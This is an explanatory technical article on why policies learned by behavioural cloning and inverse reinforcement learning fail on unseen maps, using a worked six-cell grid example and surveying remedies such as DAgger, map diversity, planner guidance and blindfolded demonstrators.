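# Transferring Learned Agent Policies to Unseen Maps: Why Inverse Reinforcement Learning Fails to Generalise, and the Proposed Remedies

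## Maps, policies, rewards and values

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert can be a person, such as a taxi driver or someone steering a robot arm, or another program. Each recording, or demonstration, is a trajectory, which is the sequence of states the expert passed through and the actions it took in them. An agent trained this way can do well while its surroundings stay the same, but it often fails when walls move, a road closes or two rooms swap places.

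Behavioural cloning learns from demonstrations by copying the expert's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward function that would explain those actions, and the agent then plans with that reward. IRL is appealing partly because rewards are thought to transfer to changed surroundings better than policies do, an idea that *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits to Stuart Russell. In practice, the recovered reward often fails on the new layout too. Explaining why requires a few exact definitions and an example small enough to check by hand.

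### A grid of six cells

Most work in this area describes a task as a Markov decision process. In the version that Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, use, the process has five parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function r(s, a), the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s;
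- a discount factor γ, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

Work on transfer usually adds a rule for where the agent starts. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Take six cells, with a, b, c along the bottom and d, e, f above them. The agent starts at a and can move up, down, left or right. A move into a wall or off the edge leaves it where it was. Entering c pays 1 and ends the episode, every other move pays 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. There are two maps, with # marking a wall:

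```
Map A        Map B

d  e  f      d  #  f
a  #  c      a  b  c
```

On map A the expert walks a–d–e–f–c. On map B the wall has moved from b to e, and the short way along the bottom is open.

A map is whatever arrangement of cells, walls, roads or rooms determines where each action leads, so a new map means a new transition function. The difference can be small. Among the cells that are open on both maps, the two transition functions differ only for moving right from a, moving right from d and moving left from f. The reward function is the same on both maps. It gives a reward of 1 for moving down from f and 1 for moving right from b, though on map A the agent is never at b and so never receives the second reward.

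A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The aim is to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the agent's rewards with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The expert on map A gets a reward of 0 for each of its first three moves and 1 for the fourth (t = 3), so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. This discounting keeps the sum finite even when an episode never ends.

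The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards under a given policy. Its companion Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy after that. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average of V(s′) over the next states s′

V(s) = the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy takes in s

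For the best possible policy, the average in the lower line becomes a maximum, so V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) among the actions available in s. The state reached when the episode ends has value 0 because no reward follows it.

The equations for the grid are easy to solve by working backwards from c. On map A, moving down from f gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so f has a value of 1. The best move from e leads to f and gives no reward, so e has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the same way, d has a value of 0.81 and a has a value of 0.729. On map B, b has a value of 1, a has a value of 0.9, and d, whose only exit is down through a, has a value of 0.81.

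| Cell | True value on map A | Best move | True value on map B | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.729 | up | 0.9 | right |
| b | wall | – | 1 | right |
| d | 0.81 | right | 0.81 | down |
| e | 0.9 | right | wall | – |
| f | 1 | down | 1 (no route from a) | down |

Cell d has the same value on both maps but a different best move. A value measures only how good a cell is. To choose an action, the agent also needs the transition function, which specifies where each move leads.

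Value iteration is the standard way to compute these values on a grid too large to solve by hand. It starts from any guess, such as zero for every cell, and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation for the best policy to all cells at once. The effect of the reward spreads outwards from the goal one cell per sweep. On map A, the first sweep gives f its value of 1, the second gives e its value of 0.9, and the next two give d and then a their values.

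### Copying actions and inferring rewards

Behavioural cloning is supervised learning. As Gammelli and colleagues describe it, the designer collects pairs of states and expert actions, chooses a model, such as a neural network, and a loss that measures how far the model's actions are from the expert's, then adjusts the model until the loss is small. The walk on map A yields four training pairs (up at a, right at d, right at e, down at f) and none for b.

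IRL starts from the same recordings. Arora and Doshi define the problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given the decision process without its reward function. In the classical version, the transition function of the training map is assumed to be known. Most algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and recomputing the best policy for it, until the policy behaves like the expert. Usually, more than one reward fits the demonstrations.

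To decide which reward best explains the expert's actions, we need a model of how the reward produces them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses three common models. In the simplest, the expert is optimal and always takes an action with the highest Q. In the Bayesian model, the expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/c), where c is a constant, so better actions are more likely but the expert sometimes makes mistakes. The maximum-entropy model also makes action probabilities exponential, but with a different Q. Much of the theory of reward transfer uses this model.

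### The maximum-entropy expert

A maximum-entropy expert likes reward and also likes to keep its actions random. At every step it receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus of −(1/η) log π(a | s), which is larger the less likely the chosen action was. The number η, the inverse temperature, sets the exchange rate: with a large η the bonus hardly counts. The values that include the bonus are called soft values, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the equations for them with η set to 1. With η written in, they are:

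soft Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average of soft V(s′) over the next states s′

soft V(s) = (1/η) log Σ exp(η × soft Q(s, a)), summing over the actions a

π(a | s) = exp(η × [soft Q(s, a) − soft V(s)])

The first line is the Bellman equation again. The middle line replaces the maximum over actions with a smoothed maximum, which approaches the real one as η grows. The last line makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its soft Q-value.

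This policy model suits IRL because it gives every action a nonzero probability. A detour or slip in the recordings can be treated as a random mistake, whereas under most rewards a strictly optimal expert could not have produced it. Each reward also has a unique best policy, which simplifies the theory by removing ties.

The choice of η greatly affects the expert's behaviour. With η = 100 on map A, the expert moves up from a with probability 0.998 and completes the walk a–d–e–f–c without a wrong move about 99.7% of the time. With η = 1 and the same reward, it almost never finishes. In every cell at least three of the four moves keep the episode going, so by picking among them at random the expert earns a bonus of at least log 3, about 1.1, at every step indefinitely. The discounted total is about 11, whereas entering c gives a single reward of 1. At f, the expert therefore steps down into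 c with probability below 1 in 20,000. The Bayesian expert with its constant set to 1 would step down a little over a quarter of the time, because its Q-values contain no bonus for moving at random. The same walk can therefore be good evidence for a reward under one model of the expert and very poor evidence under another.

To fit the reward, one usually writes it as a weighted sum of features, such as "this move enters c". The algorithm starts with initial weights, computes the soft policy for them, and compares how often each feature occurs in the expert's recordings and under the soft policy, discounting later occurrences. It then raises the weight of any feature that occurs more often in the recordings, lowers the others, and repeats. Gleave and Toyer show that this is equivalent to finding the reward that makes the recordings most likely, when the likelihood discounts later actions.

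On map A the expert's discounted count for "enters c" is 0.729, the highest any policy can reach. A soft policy always falls slightly short, so with this one feature the weight would grow without limit. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by searching only among weights below a fixed size.

### What counts as a new map

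People say "a new map" for at least four different changes.

An unseen map can have a different start, so that the agent begins at e in the same grid with the same walls. It can have the same cells but different transitions, as when the wall moves from b to e. It can have new states, as in a larger maze or another city, where the agent meets places that had no counterpart in training. Or it can differ only in appearance. If someone repaints the corridors, the camera image changes but every move leads where it did before.

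Theorems about transferring rewards mostly concern changed transitions over a fixed set of states. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares decision problems with the same states and actions but different transitions and discount factors. Lazzati and Metelli let the start, the transitions and the discount factor change and keep everything else fixed. Villin and colleagues use "dynamics" to mean both the start distribution and the transitions, so their results also cover changes to the start distribution. The same restriction appears outside IRL. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) allows that states and actions could differ between settings but considers only the case where they do not.

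The restriction is convenient because a reward over fixed states and actions is just a list of numbers. The six-cell grid needs 24 of them, one for each move in each cell, and the planner for map B can use the list recovered on map A unchanged. If map B had a seventh cell, the list would lack the four numbers for that cell's moves.

It also provides a measure of success, the transfer loss. This is the value of the best policy on the new map minus the value of the policy the agent uses there, both under the true reward. Villin and colleagues include the entropy bonus in both values. On map B, the best policy earns 0.9 starting from a. An agent that wastes one move bumping into the edge and then goes straight to c earns 0.81, so its transfer loss is 0.09. An agent that never reaches c has a transfer loss of 0.9.

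Experimental work has a different focus. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 55 test environments by what varies in them. States vary in 42 of them, counting new starting positions as state variation, and transitions vary in 19. Only one environment varies transitions alone. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) sorts papers instead of environments, and most of those papers study changed transitions.

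Some of this disagreement is probably about how the state is defined. Kirk and colleagues classify MiniGrid, a family of randomly generated grid worlds, as a case of changed states, although in many of these worlds a person would see walls in new places. Both descriptions can be right. If the state is only the agent's cell, moving a wall changes the transition function. If the state is the cell plus the full wall layout, a single transition function covers every layout, and moving a wall puts the agent in a state it has never been in. The running example uses the cell alone, so map B is a case of changed transitions and the theorems can apply to it.

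That choice does not supply any missing data, though. An unseen state is one that no demonstration visited, even if the training map included it. Cell b is in map A's list of states, but it was a wall there, so the expert never entered it. On map B, the best route runs through it.

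## Why a copied policy fails on a new layout

On map B, the policy cloned from the walk on map A goes up to d and then pushes right against the wall at e forever. It never reaches c, which is two moves from the start in the other direction, so the policy's transfer loss is 0.9. Researchers have described several ways a copied policy can fail, and not all of them explain this case.

### No data for unvisited cells

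The recordings from map A never include cell b, so a policy that goes right at b fits them as well as one that goes left. A neural network will still output an action at b, but that action is a side effect of its training on other cells.

However, the agent on map B never reaches b. It goes wrong at a and d, where the expert did demonstrate a move. Going up from a was best only because b was a wall, and a recording of the move doesn't include that reason. More recordings from map A would not help, since the expert would make the same four moves each time. An occasional random slip would not help much either, because an agent that slips from d back down to a just goes up again.

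### Small errors that accumulate

On a larger map the expert leaves many cells unvisited even during training, and a copy that makes occasional mistakes will wander into them. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much these compounding errors can cost. Suppose that an episode lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the copy disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then:

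expected cost of the copy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the copied policy stays in states that the expert visits, so the chance of a mistake within T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake, it may reach states that the training data doesn't cover, where it can incur the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step. At most T steps remain, so the expected added loss is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

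With T = 100 steps and ε = 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 10. If each step had no effect on the next, the expected number of mistakes would be only Tε, or 0.1. Mistakes can build up well beyond that, as in an example by Kääriäinen that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quote in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, but at test time it must use its own last prediction instead of the correct item. For the same T and ε, the example's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes.

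A later paper, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), qualifies this result. It analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. The analysis assumes that the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's. If the expert is deterministic and the learner uses one policy for all steps, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows only linearly with episode length, or not at all if the total reward has a fixed cap. With a separate policy for each step, the growth can again be quadratic. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the copy worse.

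Both analyses train and test on the same map. In the six-cell grid, the copy agrees with the expert in every cell the expert visits, so ε is 0 and the bound correctly allows no loss on map A. The bound does not apply to map B, where the same copy loses everything. Compounding errors can make a failed transfer worse, but they do not cause the agent to get stuck at d.

### Asking the expert again

The standard remedy for compounding errors is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. It first trains a policy by ordinary cloning, then runs that policy. The expert labels each state the policy reaches, including those it reaches by mistake, with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these pairs to the dataset, retrains the policy on everything collected so far, and repeats.

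With enough rounds, the extra cost falls from T²ε to about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best available policy on the states collected over all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows linearly with T. When a single wrong move ruins the episode, u can be as large as T, which brings the extra cost back to about T²ε.

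On map A, DAgger changes nothing because the copy visits only the four cells that the expert has already labelled. On map B, it would work if the agent can see the walls and so tell the new labels from the old ones. On the first run, the agent reaches d and the expert gives two corrections, "right" at a and "down" at d. On the next run, the agent reaches b, where the expert's label is also "right", and after that it can reach c. Without an expert to give advice on map B, DAgger can only add data from the old map.

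### Matching walls without finding a route

An agent that sees a picture of the whole layout could in principle learn to choose its moves based on where the walls are. But when it trains on a single map, a rule like "go up in the lower-left corner" fits the recordings just as well. In the position paper *Beyond Mimicry*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) distinguish this kind of memorisation from compounding errors. An agent that memorises finds the recorded state most similar to its own and repeats the action stored with it, so it can fail without first straying from the route. They argue that most imitation learners work this way and that changing the layout reveals this.

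Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, built the Labyrinth benchmark to test such changes. Their main experiment used 100 mazes each for training, validation and testing. Every maze was five tiles by five and had a different arrangement of walls, but the start was always at the lower left and the goal at the upper right. The agent saw the whole maze and learned from recordings of shortest paths. Methods that practise in the environment could do so only in the training mazes.

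| Method | Training mazes solved | Validation mazes solved | Test mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 37% | 6% | 2% |
| DAgger | 57% | 5% | 4% |
| GAIL | 61% | 9% | 3% |
| SQIL | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| BCO | 70% | 2% | 3% |
| IUPE | 75% | 21% | 5% |
| Cloning, ten times more training | 100% | 41% | 34% |
| Cloning, ResNet-18 network | 100% | 56% | 53% |

GAIL trains the agent to make moves that a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's, and SQIL imitates through reinforcement learning. BCO and IUPE learn from recordings that show states but no actions. Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that plain imitation works better here than methods related to IRL. The test scores barely support this conclusion, since all six lie between 0% and 5%.

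Those six scores also exaggerate the problem of transfer, because none of the agents had mastered its training mazes. The last row is more informative because cloning with ResNet-18, a deeper image network, solved every training maze. It solved about half of the new ones. Even that score may slightly overstate how well it transfers, as small mazes with different walls can share the same route to the goal.

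To find out what the networks had learned, Gavenski and Rodrigues looked for the training images that a network represented most like a new one. For the plain imitation methods, the closest images could show the agent in a different place but with similar walls around it, so these networks had not simply memorised positions. Matching nearby walls is still a poor way to find a route. In the grid, cell d on map B has a wall on its right, just like cell a on map A, but going up from d leads nowhere.

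### New starts in the same world

Many imitation benchmarks would not reveal this failure. In MountainCar, a standard test in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill, Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded one sequence of actions and replayed it blindly in 100 new episodes. The replay averaged −104.9, above the −110 threshold for solving the task. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they found the recorded state nearest to the current one and repeated the expert's action from it. This method scored 3,530, compared with the expert's 3,536.

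That matters for judging UfO, an imitation method that Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026) present in *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*. UfO learns from recordings without actions, in two stages:

- In the reconstruction stage, one network learns from the agent's own moves to predict the next state from a state and an action. The policy learns to choose actions for which this network predicts the teacher's next state. The two take turns.
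- In the adversarial stage, which lasts only 10 passes, the prediction network stays fixed. Another network tries to tell the agent's sequences of state changes from the teacher's, and the policy learns to fool it.

The evaluation covered five simulated control tasks with 10,000 random starts not used in training. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the teacher, UfO averaged 1.02 and the next best method 1.005. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, UfO scored 9,960 against the teacher's 9,512. Its scores also varied relatively little between starts, which is a sign of better generalisation, according to the paper.

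"Unseen" here means a new starting state. The robot and its physics stay the same, so these results don't test transfer to new maps. On Hopper, UfO scored 3,573, only about 1% more than the nearest-state lookup. A new layout would also undermine the first stage, because the prediction network learns the transition function of the training environment. If a wall moved, the network would keep predicting the old moves until it had new data.

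### New routes and new warehouses

A better test separates a new route through a known building from a route through an unknown one. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *IndustryNav*, a simulation of 24 warehouses with moving forklifts, robots and workers. They trained two kinds of policy. Both receive depth images and the coordinates of the agent and the goal. One was trained with DAgger to imitate A\*, a path planner that has the full map. The other was trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error.

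For each method, they trained one policy on scenes 1–18 and another on all 24 scenes, then tested both on the same 24 tasks in scenes 19–24. None of the tasks' start and goal pairs had appeared in training, so the policy trained on all the scenes faced new routes in known warehouses, while the other faced new warehouses.

| Method and measure | Trained on scenes 1–18 | Trained on scenes 1–24 |
|---|---|---|
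| DAgger, goals reached | 25% (6 of 24) | 46% (11 of 24) |
| DAgger, forward moves that collided | 30% | 16% |
| PPO, goals reached | 42% (10 of 24) | 67% (16 of 24) |
| PPO, forward moves that collided | 25% | 19% |

New routes were difficult even in the training warehouses, where DAgger missed more than half of the goals and PPO missed a third. In new warehouses, the share of goals missed rose by another 21 percentage points for DAgger and 25 for PPO, and both collided more often. An evaluation that varied only the routes would have considerably overstated how well these policies navigate.

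The gap is five tasks for DAgger and six for PPO, but how much of it comes from unfamiliar layouts is less certain. Li and colleagues call the results descriptive and say that isolating the effect of layout would take equal training budgets and repeated runs. The policies trained on all 24 scenes had also seen a third more warehouses, so some of their advantage may come from variety. Still, both methods did worse on new warehouses by every measure in the comparison.

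The A\* planner reached every goal in 96 tasks across all 24 scenes because it works out a route on each new map. The policy that copied its moves did not learn to do this. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model with no training in these warehouses, reached 59% of the goals on the same tasks, and 81% when it also had a view from above.

### Moving well towards the wrong place

So far the agent has failed by getting stuck or colliding, but it can also move competently to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the first kind of failure a capability generalisation failure and the second goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the reward on map B were at d instead of c. An agent that had learned to head for the lower-right corner would walk a–b–c without error and receive no reward.

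To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of a trajectory, that the agent is pursuing some reward or that it is following an arbitrary rule. They calculate the trajectory's probability under each explanation, averaging over the possible rewards or rules. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the reward explanation.

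They computed both in a small gridworld. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting position changed. The comparison is necessary because some reward fits almost any behaviour. The copied policy that ends up at d on map B could be pursuing a reward for being at d, but an agent with that reward could stay there just as well by pushing up or left. The longer the policy pushes only to the right, the better the arbitrary rule explains its behaviour.

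The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the best-known evidence comes from watching what agents do. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents in randomly generated mazes, with a piece of cheese always in the upper-right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agents ignored it and went to the corner. Letting the cheese appear in a wider area during training helped, but the agents kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

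Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. In mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials where the red line blocked the way. It had learned the colour more strongly than the shape.

An agent may also pursue different goals in different mazes, rather than a single wrong one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five area at the upper right. The network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds this test with an adjustable probability of moving the cheese to a random place.

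The learned values can also go wrong, and in a different way from the policy. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent's value estimates were high near the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the estimates peaked just before it, but the agent went straight through in all 114 trials.

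All of these agents trained on the true reward rather than by copying an expert. Their training mazes and levels varied constantly, and the test mainly changed the target. The lesson for copying is indirect but fairly strong. If the expert always walks to cheese in the corner, we cannot tell from its recordings whether it was going to the cheese or to the corner.

### Predicting which target an agent will choose

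Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict from an agent's training history which target it would pick. They trained 298 agents in random eight-by-eight mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object, and some mazes contained a distractor with no reward. After training, each agent played 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects, in mazes that contained both.

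The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the preferred object in 90% of the remaining pairs that were not near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on one object and then another still favoured features of the first.

Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training changes them. An object's value is

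v = φ · Sw

where φ marks the object's colour and shape, and the matrix S sets how strongly each feature counts and how far learning about one spills over to others. In a maze with two objects, the model gives the agent three outcomes, with probabilities proportional to exp(v₁) and exp(v₂) for the objects and 1 for reaching neither.

Simulated training increases the sum of the probability of reaching the goal and τ times an entropy term, which keeps the model from becoming certain. Without a distractor, training stops when the goal's value equals 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the goal's final value is 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal in 81% of episodes. The same updates also change the values of other objects, especially those that share features with the goal.

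For example, suppose an agent trained only on a red cross must choose between a blue cross and a red plus sign. With the published values of S, τ and the starting w, the equations give it a 57% chance of reaching the blue cross first and a 12% chance of reaching the red plus first. In the remaining episodes it reaches neither.

The model uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error as the divergence between predicted and observed choices, where 0 is perfect. For training histories left out of the fit, the error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for a baseline that treats all three outcomes as equally likely. A version that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse, at 0.207. Ignoring only the order of the stages made almost no difference (0.155), so the model's accuracy depends much more on what an agent trained on than on the order of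 its training.

The predictions are good, but the setting was narrow. All the agents used PPO with the same type of network, each training history was run only once, and the test mazes had the same kind of random walls as the training mazes. The method also needs choices from many similar agents before it can predict those of a new one. The model can therefore help predict which object an agent will head for, but it has not been tested on layouts where the agent may be unable to find the way.

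## How far more maps and different demonstrations help

The simplest remedy is to keep the copied policy and change the recordings. The designer can record the expert on more maps or ask for a different style of demonstration.

Map diversity means how many layouts the training data covers and how much they differ, regardless of how many trajectories it contains. One walk on map B adds two new training pairs, "right" at a and "right" at b, while more walks on map A add none. The agent must now see the walls, because the best move from a is up on one map and right on the other. If it sees which neighbouring cells are open, a simple rule fits both maps: go right if possible, and otherwise go up from the bottom row or down from the top row.

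That rule fails on a third map, where all six cells are open but thin walls cut b off from c and e, so b is a dead end and the best route is a–d–e–f–c. Cell a has the same open neighbours as on map B. An agent that sees only the walls around it must follow the same policy there on both maps, so no amount of training will give it the best move on both. It needs a view of the whole layout, a memory of where it has been, or directions from a planner.

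### Training on four kinds of map

Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, varied the kind of map while keeping the amount of training fixed. A simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal using laser distance readings and the goal's direction and distance. Four programs generated the maps:

- Sparse maps have obstacles scattered in open space.
- Maze maps have right-angled corridors and many dead ends.
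- Graph maps have irregular corridors that meet at varying angles.
- WFC maps come from wave function collapse, a method that assembles tiles according to rules about which can be neighbours. They include warehouses, caverns, labyrinths and scattered obstacles.

The researchers trained one specialist policy on each generator and a combined policy on all four. They trained each policy for 100 million steps and repeated the training with three random seeds. The maps changed every million steps, so each specialist saw many layouts of a single kind. The table shows the percentage of goals reached on 1,000 test maps per generator.

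| Policy trained on | Sparse maps | Mazes | Graph maps | WFC maps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse maps | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Graph maps | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| WFC maps | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four kinds | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The sparse specialist drove straight at the goal and collided in 96.7% of mazes. The maze specialist had trouble in open space, where it could overshoot the goal and circle it until time ran out. The WFC specialist averaged 84% on the three generators it had not trained on, compared with 34% for the sparse specialist. WFC maps are the most varied, but they also include labyrinths and scattered obstacles, so the other kinds of map were not entirely new to the WFC specialist.

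On every generator, the combined policy beat the best specialist or came within half a point of it, with only about a quarter as much practice on each kind of map. This is good evidence that variety matters beyond the number of maps. But all its test maps came from generators it had trained on, so its 91.5% doesn't measure how well it would do on a fifth kind. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on generated video-game levels and found that success on human-designed levels depended heavily on the generator, which is a reason for caution about new kinds of map.

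These policies also learned by reinforcement learning with PPO, not from demonstrations. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) found that methods trained on fixed recordings, including behavioural cloning, do worse in new environments than reinforcement learning with live practice. A policy copied from demonstrations on the same maps might therefore score lower.

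### What a reactive policy lacks

Mazes remained the combined policy's weak point. The policy collided in only 4.2% of them but ran out of time in 19.1%. It had learned to avoid walls, but not to take a long detour when the direct route was blocked.

In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues gave some policies directions from an A\* planner, in the form of five arrows that each covered half a metre of the planned route. They gave other policies a memory layer. All the policies trained on the four generators and earned reward for progress along the planned route, whether or not they could see the arrows. The researchers also tested a simple controller that follows the planner's route at a fixed top speed without any learning.

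| Method | Mazes solved | Mean over all four generators |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 70.3% | 90.2% |
| Learned policy with memory | 81.0% | 93.5% |
| Learned policy with directions | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Learned policy with both | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| Simple controller at 1 m/s | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Simple controller at 2 m/s | 0.8% | 24.9% |

The arrows supply what the agent at a was missing on the third map. The planner works out the route from the new layout, and the policy has to follow it without hitting anything, a skill that changes much less from map to map. The slow controller supports this reading, since it beat the learned policy that had no directions. Learning mainly added speed control. The learned policies could drive at up to 3 m/s because they slowed down for tight passages.

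The planner found the routes on new maps, as it did in the warehouse simulation, so the rise from 90.2% to 98.9% does not mean that the policy learned to find them. The planner also needs a map of each new place. Memory can partly substitute for that map. In a maze-like course built for a real robot, the combined policy drove into the same dead end twice and failed, while the policy with memory explored two dead ends and then reached the goal.

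Another option is to include the planner's search in the demonstrations. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022) describes agents that learn to imitate both the steps of a breadth-first search and the move it produces. Breadth-first search explores a maze outwards one step at a time. Plain cloning, which imitates only the moves, succeeded almost every time in its training mazes but never in unseen mazes of 32 by 32 cells. The agents that also imitated the search generalised to unseen mazes.

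### Demonstrators who cannot see the map

An expert who sees the whole maze takes the shortest path, so each move depends on the details of that maze. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, propose hiding most of the maze from the expert, who then has to explore and back out of dead ends. They argue that this behaviour depends less on the particular maze and should transfer better. The agent still trains on full images of the maze, paired with the expert's actions. It needs a memory because the next move depends on where it has already been.

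In the grid, a blindfolded expert at cell a sees the same two openings on map B and on the third map. Suppose it always tries right first. On map B it reaches cell c in two moves. On the third map it enters cell b, comes back and takes the long way round, using six moves instead of four. A single policy with memory can copy both walks. The detour lowers the policy's return on the third map from 0.729 to 0.59, but the policy still reaches the goal.

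Zisselman and colleagues support the argument with a bound on the value that the copied policy loses, averaged over maps. Leaving out constants, it is:

loss ≤ RH × [ε₁ + ε₂ + √(I · |A| · log(|A|/δ) / m) + log(|Π| · m/δ) / n]

Here m is the number of training maps and n is the number of demonstrations per map. R is the largest possible total reward, H is the episode length, |A| is the number of actions and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. ε₁ measures how often the expert departs from the best policy, and ε₂ measures how often the copy departs from the expert on the training data. I is the amount of information about the particular map that the expert's decisions use. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

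More demonstrations per map shrink only the last term of the bound. Halving the square-root term takes four times as many maps or an expert who uses a quarter of the information. The bound is far too loose to predict scores, so the experiments are stronger evidence. With 200 maps, four actions, 500 steps, I = 1 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone allows a loss of about 150 times the largest possible reward.

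Twenty volunteers played 200 levels each of two video games, with and without the blindfold. In one game a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and in the other the player must also collect keys and open locks. Policies cloned from the two sets of recordings did about equally well on the training levels. On new levels, the policy cloned from blindfolded players kept improving as training went on, while the other got slightly worse.

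A smaller experiment with the cheese maze used 100 levels and 2,000 trajectories of each type. On new levels, the blindfolded version scored 6.37 out of 10, against 3.35 for the ordinary version. Blindfolded players took longer routes, averaging 52 steps instead of 29, so their trajectories contained more data. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers gave the ordinary version 4,608 trajectories from the same levels, which came to slightly more steps. Its score rose only to 3.65. In an earlier experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, even 15,385 trajectories from a trained agent on 200 levels gave a score of only 4.46.

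The idea also worked on a robot arm that inserts pegs into holes, where the blindfold masked the hole's shape. After training on square and star-shaped pegs, the ordinary copy inserted two unseen shapes, a plus and an ellipse, in 20% and 17% of attempts. The copy of the blindfolded expert succeeded in 100% and 96%. Moderate random noise in the expert's camera image also helped, giving 96% and 79%. With the strongest noise, the experts failed 42% of the time, and the copy's success fell to 21% and 54%. A designer therefore has to find, for each task, a blindfold that forces exploration but still lets the expert succeed.

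### New routes through one known maze

Jacobson and Xue (2026), in *Zero-shot Imitation Learning by Latent Topology Mapping*, report 55% success on unseen tasks in a 3D maze, compared with 6% for the best alternative. Only the combinations of start and goal were new, as the maze's walls, doors, keys and diamonds stayed in the same places.

The agent had to unlock doors, fetch two diamonds and deposit them in the right order. Three starting positions and 12 ordered pairs of diamonds made 36 tasks. The researchers recorded one successful demonstration for each of 18 tasks, along with 120 failed demonstrations. They then tested the agent on the other 18 tasks. Every goal in the test had appeared in a successful demonstration from a different starting position.

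ZALT identifies hubs, situations where recorded trajectories meet or part. It builds a graph with a link wherever a demonstration went from one hub to the next, then clones a short policy for each link. A separate network estimates which hub can come next, given the hubs already visited. To solve a new task, ZALT searches for a likely chain of hubs and runs the short policies in turn. It solved 10 of the 18 new tasks, while the best alternative solved one. When a plain search of the graph replaced the network, ZALT solved none, because the resulting plans included impossible steps such as opening the blue lock with the red key.

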